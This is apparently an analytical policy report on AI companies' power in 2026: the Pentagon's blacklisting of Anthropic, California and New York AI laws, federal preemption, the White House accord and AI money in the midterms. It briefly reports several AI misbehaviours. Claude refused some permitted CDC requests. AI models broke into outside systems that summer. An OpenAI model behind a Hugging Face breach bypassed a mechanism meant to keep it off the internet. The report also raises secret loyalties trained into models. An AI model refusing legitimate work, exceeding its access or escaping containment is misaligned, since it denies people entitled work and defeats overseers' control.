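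On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The second designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' military work.

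### How much control Anthropic had

Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or see what soldiers ask it, so the company might never have known if the military had broken the terms. A new version reaches the military only after the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers have tested it.

The appeals court instead stressed the control that Anthropic has before delivery. Training shapes what a model will refuse to do, so Anthropic doesn't need a remote switch. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and Lin saw no sign of malice. Still, the incident supports the majority's general point. Testing can catch many refusals, but it can't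 cover every order that might be given in a war.

This also applies to Anthropic's competitors, since every frontier company trains its models to refuse some requests. A company with bad intentions could use the same training stage to insert the secret loyalties that Davidson and colleagues worry about. The Pentagon's fear was therefore reasonable about AI suppliers in general, but the government presented little evidence that it was reasonable about Anthropic.

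### How hard Claude was to replace

Civilian agencies dropped Claude quickly. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Agencies probably used it mostly for office work that another chatbot could do, but there were some signs of deeper dependence. The health department told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it didn't yet know what relied on Claude. The agency that looks after nuclear weapons told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, so at least some projects stopped instead of switching.

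The military found it harder to stop using Claude. A Pentagon memo in early March gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and Hegseth told Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. The Pentagon was therefore relying in wartime on a supplier it had just called a threat. A Military Times headline on 19 March reported that military users found dumping Claude "not so easy". One Pentagon technologist told Reuters that the dispute made officials realise how heavily they depended on one provider (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*).

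Officials thought they would need 180 days, though the job may have taken more or less time. Six months is still much shorter than the three years the Navy estimated for moving its cloud away from Microsoft. The military was losing a model that other companies could roughly match, and it could keep Palantir's Maven and the other software that connects models to its data.

### Who gained, and on what terms

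OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the action against Anthropic, as Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) notes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement reflected two of the company's principles, a ban on domestic mass surveillance and human responsibility for the use of force. These sound close to the limits over which Anthropic had just lost its contract. But Hegseth's January order required every contract to allow "any lawful use", so OpenAI's principles probably restrain the military only as far as existing law and policy do. Amodei told his staff that the deal's "safety layer" was "safety theater", though his judgement needs some discounting because OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken his customer.

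Smaller firms also gained, as did the seven companies that later won deals for classified systems. EdgeRunner AI had waited more than a year for a Space Force contract, and signed it within weeks of the dispute becoming public. Its chief executive told Stone that he couldn't prove a connection but had "a sneaky suspicion". Smack Technologies, a 19-person company, said military officials were asking for demonstrations and wanted to move faster. Founders looking for investors have an incentive to describe demand as booming, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a signed contract.

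More suppliers should leave the military less dependent on any one of them, but each supplier also learned from the same events that refusing can be expensive. Anthropic said in a lawsuit that the designation lost it billions of dollars in business, many times the $200 million ceiling on its contract, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about making their disputes with the Pentagon public. If they do, the public will hear less about what the military asks AI companies for.

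### Whose power grew

Two parties were trying to gain power here, so the four questions have two sets of answers.

| | Anthropic's limits | The government's blacklisting |
|---|---|---|
| Power gained | A say in what the military could do with Claude | A way to exclude a supplier over its contract terms, with no proof of bad intent |
| Means | Contract terms and training, both legal | Orders and two designations, one of which a court found illegal |
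| Who could have stopped it | The Pentagon, by buying elsewhere | Courts and Congress |
| Reversed? | Yes, once the Pentagon switched to suppliers that accepted its terms | Partly, by one court after six months |

The dispute is good evidence for doubting that AI companies could dominate a government. Anthropic, a leading company, refused to give way on two clauses, and the president cut it off the next day. Its best protection was a court, which it needed to limit the punishment rather than to keep its say over military policy. It has since signed a voluntary accord with the same administration.

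The dispute is less reassuring as evidence that the public controls AI. A private company was setting limits on military conduct, and its only standing to do so was that it made the product. The executive branch removed those limits and then gave business to firms that accepted its terms, without involving voters or Congress in either step. On the democratic account of domination, the citizens whom the surveillance limit was meant to protect had no more say after the blacklisting than before it.

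The Pentagon may also have given up more than it stood to gain from removing the two limits. In the earlier example of lock-in, an agency would pay $60 million to leave its supplier. Suppose the supplier's restrictions cost the agency only $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. Leaving would then cost more than accepting them. But if accepting them led three other suppliers to demand the same restrictions, the total cost would be 4 × $25 million = $100 million, and the agency would save money by leaving the first supplier to deter the others. Lin found that the government did want to make a public example of Anthropic. A large buyer with other suppliers to deter can therefore be tougher than its dependence on any one supplier would suggest.

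### If there had been no substitute

If no rival had been able to do Claude's work, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier to influence or turn to. It could have accepted the limits, at least until a competitor caught up, or tried to force Anthropic to comply. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that he would have considered compulsion. That might have secured the version of Claude that the military already had, since Anthropic couldn't switch it off. But making unwilling researchers build a good successor would have been much harder, and AI advances so quickly that an old model soon loses much of its value.

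This had a small real test on 7 April, less than six weeks after the blacklisting, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began deploying it, and that White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together. Lin took the government's interest as a sign that it didn't think Anthropic would sabotage its systems. It also suggests that officials' resolve weakened when Anthropic had something they couldn't easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic provided this help to national security customers for free, and Lin doesn't report that it won any concessions in return.

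As long as the Pentagon can buy from another supplier, Anthropic's refusal limits only what Anthropic sells, and Hegseth's talk of a veto is exaggerated. If Anthropic were the only possible supplier, the same refusal would be a veto over military policy, however sensible its two limits. The Pentagon would then have a much stronger case against company-made rules, but much less power to do anything about them.

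## State AI laws, federal preemption and the White House accord

The contract terms that Anthropic fought over bind one company and one customer, whereas a law binds every company, including future ones, so influence over its wording matters much more. Since 2024 several American states have tried to regulate frontier AI, and companies have tried to soften or override those laws. Congress has passed no general safety law, and in September 2026 the White House instead accepted voluntary promises from six companies.

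### How capture works and how to show it

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, because even honest officials can end up writing the rule a company wants. Suppose a rule would cost an AI company $100 million a year and save each of 340 million Americans 50 cents. The rule is worth $170 million to the public, more than it costs, but the company has good reason to hire lobbyists and almost nobody else will write a letter over 50 cents. The officials drafting the rule therefore hear mostly from the company. They also depend on it for facts, such as what a safety test costs, and some of them may later want to work there.

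*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treats a policy as the result of regulatory capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it. This excludes bad laws that legislators wrote unprompted, as well as lobbying that fails or that improves a law.

Anyone alleging capture therefore has to show what a law in the public interest would have contained, that the actual law falls short of it, and that the actual law would have been better if the companies had stayed out. The last step is usually the hardest, because legislators may have had their own reasons to agree with the companies. The first is also difficult. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, the experts named 14 different goals.

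### What two studies found

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in January and February 2024, before any American state had a law on frontier models. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five researchers, and ten people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. Nobody they contacted worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

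| Mechanism | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: funding or promoting helpful research | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what officials get to know | 9 |

Most of the experts interviewed did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They mainly feared that rules would be weak or absent. In the classic theory of capture, large companies want strict rules that keep out new competitors, but only three of the experts discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition.

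*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper by Birhane, Angius and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2026, sorts the ways companies influence regulation into 27 mechanisms and looks for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were a sample of Reuters stories published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common argument against rules was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles.

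These counts depend heavily on the researchers' judgment and on the choice of articles. Two researchers labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum and 3% of the Reuters sample. The list of mechanisms also includes hyping a technology and complaining about unfair rules, which companies can do without changing any law. Most of the 249 instances are attempts at influence under Wei and colleagues' definition, and some may have failed.

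Neither study can show that companies caused any particular rule. Wei and colleagues collected informed opinions, and Birhane and colleagues write that their results are not evidence about causal effects. They still conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, a stronger claim than their data support.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined whether companies swamp regulators with technical material, a more specific sign of capture. They analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests about AI and found that businesses cited less evidence than universities, governments and civil society groups did in comments of the same length. This is some evidence against capture through public comments, but a company that can meet officials privately has less need to file a well-referenced comment.

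A causal study of lobbying would need to compare, for example, similar bills in states where companies lobbied hard and states where they didn't. Too few states have passed frontier AI laws for that, and companies presumably lobby hardest against the bills that threaten them most. The next best evidence comes from successive drafts of the same law.

### How the California and New York laws changed

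California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down and undergo yearly outside audits. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments in July 2024, and the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, made several of them. The amended bill no longer let the attorney general sue over careless safety practices before any harm had occurred, and it dropped a planned agency for frontier models. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but it wasn't certain. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls this waffling. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned Newsom that the bill could hurt California's innovation economy, and he vetoed it.

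Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Shortly before the final vote, legislators deleted a requirement for outside audits, which technology companies had long argued were too burdensome. Anthropic endorsed the bill, while OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

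New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed the law in December. The changes removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text in line with California's law. New York's law is still stricter in places. For example, it gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

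In both states, companies asked for weaker terms and got many of them. That is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of capture, because reasonable people can prefer the final versions, given that "unreasonable risk" is a vague standard and matching California's rules spares companies from following two sets of rules. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want a law that codifies what they already do, since it costs them little and forces competitors to match it. SB 53 fits this description well, because the leading developers were already publishing safety frameworks. But a company that breaks its own framework in California now risks a fine, which it didn't in 2024.

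### The attempts to override state laws

Companies can also ask Congress for preemption, a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. An act of Congress would do more for AI companies than New Jersey's holding-company law did for Standard Oil, because it could stop every state from regulating them. The companies have a reasonable argument for preemption, since a model is the same product in every state and a small developer would struggle to follow fifty sets of rules. But the first serious proposal would have overridden state laws without putting federal rules in their place.

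In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Large technology companies lobbied for the moratorium. Anthropic's Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt, and many Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties also opposed it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because even the moratorium's main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. The vote is still strong evidence against the idea that AI companies had captured Congress, since they lost on what was probably their most valuable request.

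After supporters of preemption failed to add it to the yearly defence bill, President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override conflicting parts of laws like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. Neither the order nor the proposal had produced a court ruling by late November.

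States can weaken their laws before a judge rules, though. Colorado's 2024 AI Act set rules for systems that help make decisions about people's jobs, loans and housing. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably helped bring about the change, but Colorado might have weakened the law without them, since Polis had signed the original act with reservations and the legislature had already delayed it once.

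Congress has meanwhile moved towards protecting state laws. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a framework that would have overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published a revised version that sets minimum federal protections and lets states keep stronger ones. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

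The shift probably came largely from that summer's incidents, in which AI models broke into outside systems, and from an election that gave Democrats control of the House from January. But none of these proposals is law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). So the laws of California and New York still stand, with no federal law to strengthen or replace them.

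### What the companies promised the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

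1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

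The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place. They had not always worked; in August, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had bypassed a mechanism meant to keep it off the internet.

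On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. Each company must set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The board committees and the standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Each company will have to hire an auditor up to a month before the standards for the controls exist. The "key areas" that the controls should monitor are also not fully defined.

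Nobody has legal power to enforce the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. There are no penalties for missing the deadlines (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The administration can still punish a company informally, as it did when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. A company might keep its promises for fear of losing contracts or export permits. But enforcement would then depend on what the president wants, and a company he likes could probably miss a deadline without being punished.

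### The bills in Congress

Three proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and allow the government to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares them. In October, Politico published a fourth proposal, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers.

| Proposal | Who checks the models | How the government could block one | Stronger state laws |
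|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors the companies hire | The accord gives it no such power | Unaffected |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators that certify themselves | By persuading a federal court | Overridden for frontier safety |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent verification organisations | Through the new regulator | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By refusing approval before release | Kept |
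| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | By order of the Commerce Secretary | Kept |

FRONTIER is the least demanding of the three congressional proposals, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. MONITOR, from Senator Adam Schiff, would license advanced models. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, so the government may already have more say over releases than the accord suggests. SAFE AI would go furthest, making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people and letting regulators limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer, while the other two proposals have none.

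Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge who owed no deference to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of releasing it. The department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. The draft would also override California's and New York's frontier AI laws and a similar one from Illinois, SB 315.

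Hashim's article, a commentary, credits the draft with good provisions on security and automated AI research. Anthropic also had an understandable reason to want a judge involved, since the executive branch had just blacklisted it. But the draft would have restricted regulators' power over every company and replaced state laws that Anthropic had supported. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

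### Whether the companies are writing their own rules

Critics of the accord object that the companies choose and pay their auditors and help write the standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the accord makes industry self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of alarming safety failures. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". This could also happen under the accord, since a company that dislikes a strict auditor can hire another.

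Two weeks before the accord, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Center for AI Safety's political arm asked the Senate for the opposite arrangement. Its letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), called for mandatory audits, standards set by the government instead of the companies, and freedom for states to go further.

Defenders of the accord can reply that voluntary steps are faster. The accord gives companies about three months to hire auditors, while most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, if it is enacted at all. Because AI changes quickly, a weak check now may prevent more harm than a strong one in 2028. The government also has too few experts to write good standards without the companies, and officials could learn from the first audits what a useful law should require.

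Voluntary promises have also become binding before. In July 2023, seven companies made safety commitments to the Biden White House. That October, an executive order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government, but Trump later revoked it. The safety frameworks that companies began publishing voluntarily in 2023 have lasted longer because California made them compulsory in 2025.

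This record supports the reply but also shows a drawback. When a voluntary practice becomes law, the law tends to require roughly what companies were already doing. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about this, because early self-regulation can set the agenda for later rules. Outside audits, which California's legislators dropped in 2025 and the companies promised voluntarily a year later, will be a useful test of the accord. It will have helped if Congress now makes the audits compulsory, with auditors that companies can't pick or dismiss, but it will have protected companies from regulation if legislators cite it as a reason to wait.

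### Where the companies disagreed

The industry was divided. Anthropic and OpenAI took different sides on SB 53, and xAI sued Colorado. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

These splits help legislators because when one leading developer endorses a bill, others find it harder to claim that compliance is impossible, much as freight customers gave Congress an informed opponent to the railroads. But the companies mostly disagree about how strict the rules should be. OpenAI's request to Newsom and Anthropic's draft both pointed towards one national standard in place of separate state duties, and neither would have given the government an easy way to stop a release.

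So far the companies have gained mostly time and milder laws, and governments could take back both. The accord gives companies no legal rights, so Congress can replace it with an ordinary statute, and states can pass stricter laws in the meantime. A preemption statute would be much harder to undo, because repealing it would normally take 60 votes in the Senate. Until it was repealed, states could not pass stricter rules even if their voters wanted them.

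## AI industry money in the 2026 US midterm elections

Whether Congress overrides state AI laws depends partly on who is elected to it, and in 2026 AI companies and their investors tried to influence those elections on a large scale for the first time. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks that disagreed about regulation, and most of what they and smaller AI groups spent on close races in November backed losing candidates. This is good evidence that AI money can't reliably get candidates elected. It is harder to tell whether the money changes what legislators dare to propose.

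### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its largest donors. The Texas Tribune (2026) names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, as another backer. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the group's stated mission is to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China get ahead in AI.

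Public First launched a few months later to counter it. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit tied to the network's super PACs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. The table uses totals from PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers*, a tracker of federal election filings.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
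| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Spent on races by 11 November 2026 | $36.0 million | $26.8 million |
| Part of that spent against candidates | $8.2 million | $1.4 million |

Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not spend the company's donation on elections. The donation can still free up money for campaigns, because a group that pays its staff with Anthropic's money has more of its other donors' money left. Nonprofits of this kind don't have to name their donors publicly.

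Smaller groups account for the rest of the $79 million. They include Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that ran ads promoting AI. Donors gave far more than the groups spent on candidates. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a case study by the Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter campaign finance rules, counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors by late September.

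### Punishing one opponent

Both networks copied Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's strategy as building a huge reserve of money, using it to punish candidates who want stricter rules, and rewarding friendly candidates in both parties.

In 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, on ads that didn't mention crypto. She lost her primary. Fairshake then spent about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who was a prominent critic of the crypto industry, and he lost too. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, boasted that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".

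The strategy works by frightening candidates whom the group never attacks. Suppose the group had $10 million and 40 legislators were considering sponsoring a strict AI bill. Split evenly, the money would come to $250,000 per legislator, too little to scare most of them. But if the group promised to spend all of it against the bill's first sponsor, each of the 40 would risk facing a $10 million campaign. If nobody sponsored the bill, the group would keep its money and could make the same threat the next year.

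The threat works only if legislators believe it, so the network must carry it out at least once, preferably against someone well known. It also fails if many legislators sponsor the bill on the same day, because the network can't afford to attack them all.

### The Bores race

Leading the Future targeted Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, an open seat in Manhattan. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries nationwide, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing Bores. PaidForPolitics, using later filings, puts the spending on Bores at $23.2 million, with $15.0 million for him and $8.2 million against.

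The $8.2 million was also Leading the Future's network's total spending against all candidates, to the nearest $100,000. The network opposed essentially one candidate and supported about 50 others, which is consistent with a strategy of deterrence.

Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but Lasher is no friendlier to its aims. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes. A politician who followed the race would probably conclude that supporting AI regulation is safe, at least in Manhattan, but that leading the fight for it can be risky.

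Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits until Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks made him famous, but Public First spent nearly twice as much promoting him, so his rise is weak evidence of a backlash.

Public First's spending also shows that legislators have less to fear from a campaign against them if they expect a rival network to respond, as with $15 million in help whenever someone spends $8 million to defeat them. But they then depend on that network, which has significant backing from Anthropic, a company with its own interest in what the law requires.

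### What happened in November

After the New York primary, the networks mostly avoided close races. By late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash, as Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports. It ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

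The largest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where AI groups supported the Republican, Darline Graham. Estimates of their spending range from nearly $4.1 million (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*) to $4.8 million (Stan). Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won.

White, who tracks technology money in politics, separates races where the backed candidate was already a clear or likely favourite from competitive ones, and judges the money mainly by the competitive ones. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) applies this distinction to Fairshake, a super PAC that advertised a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). A super PAC can raise its overall rate as high as it likes by making small donations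 to candidates who are certain to win.

White's headline figures combine crypto and AI spending. The two industries spent about $250 million, of which roughly $170 million came from crypto. In the competitive races called by 4 November, they spent $74.7 million backing the losing side, but more than $64 million of that was crypto money in Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a return to the Senate. The next table therefore lists only AI money in the races White covered.

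| Race | AI money | Result for the backed candidate |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | $1.0 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Lost |
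| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Colorado 8th district | $1.6 million for Manny Rutinel (D) or against his opponent | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in the primary | Won |

About $7.6 million of this $9.5 million, or 80%, helped candidates who lost in November. Not all of these losses were defeats for light regulation, because Public First's network paid for the Alabama ads and supporters of stricter rules paid for the Colorado ads.

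PaidForPolitics gives a more favorable figure for Leading the Future's side, counting 69% of its $6.8 million in spending on called general election races as backing the winner. The remaining 31% is about $2.1 million, close to the $2.3 million PaidForPolitics records for Graham alone (a lower figure than White's or Stan's). So the network apparently won almost everywhere except the one close race where it spent heavily.

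White's method has limits. A poor record in close races doesn't prove that the ads failed, because groups tend to spend most when their candidate is in trouble. 2026 was also a good year for Democrats, who won control of Congress. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million helping Republicans and $11 million helping Democrats. Most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, and many would probably have lost anyway.

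### Lobbying

Companies also pay lobbyists to talk to whoever wins, and they have to report that spending every quarter. The figures below cover federal lobbying in the first half of 2026.

| Company | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | about $13 million |
| Google | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million |

The last four come from the Norwegian site Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta's total is calculated from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), which reports that Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter, 15% less than in the first. Nvidia spent $1.25 million in the second quarter. Compared with the first half of 2025, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending and OpenAI nearly doubled its own. Google and Microsoft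 spent about as much as in earlier years.

Lobbying spending kept rising in the third quarter. Meta spent $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, 23% more than in the second quarter. *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), from the Albanian news site 24 Orë, gives nearly $6 million for the same three companies. Both counts show a clear increase. POGO seems to count more broadly throughout, since its growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Stan's figures add up to $4.4 million.

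These sums are small next to the election money. Public First spent more on Bores than Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in six months. But lobbying buys regular contact with officials. Six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter, which Fortune (2026) calculates is one for every two members of Congress. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists met legislators from both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department about subjects including export controls and AI safety standards.

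### Payments through Delaware

Leading the Future also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an analysis by The Intercept. A super PAC must report whom it pays and why, but if it pays a new company that then hires the people who make the ads, the public record may show only the new company's name. A watchdog alleges that the practice breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

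If the allegation is right, this was illegal and nobody has yet been punished for it, but nearly everything else the networks did was legal. The Tillman Act doesn't cover independent spending, which the Supreme Court allowed companies to do without limit in *Citizens United* (2010). Congress already has the power to require fuller disclosure, but capping the spending would require a constitutional amendment or a Supreme Court reversal.

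### What political money buys

Political scientists have studied for decades whether campaign contributions buy policy, and their best-known results seem to conflict. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In three quarters of the cases, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interests. A legislator's party, beliefs and constituents explained votes much better. Defence contractors gave about $11 million in the 2000 elections, when the Pentagon was awarding contracts worth some $134 billion. The paper argued that companies would give far more if money could buy policy at that price.

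One reply is that donors may gain more from what happens before a recorded vote, such as a clause being dropped in committee or a bill never being introduced. Experimental evidence suggests that donations help with access. In Kalla and Broockman (2016), a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings and told a random selection of them that the people attending were donors. Senior officials were more than three times as likely to attend when the office had been told this. Another reply is that the older studies mostly covered contributions with legal limits. In 2026 the AI and technology companies' own PACs, whose contributions are still limited, gave campaigns $2.4 million, less than 4% of what the two super PAC networks spent.

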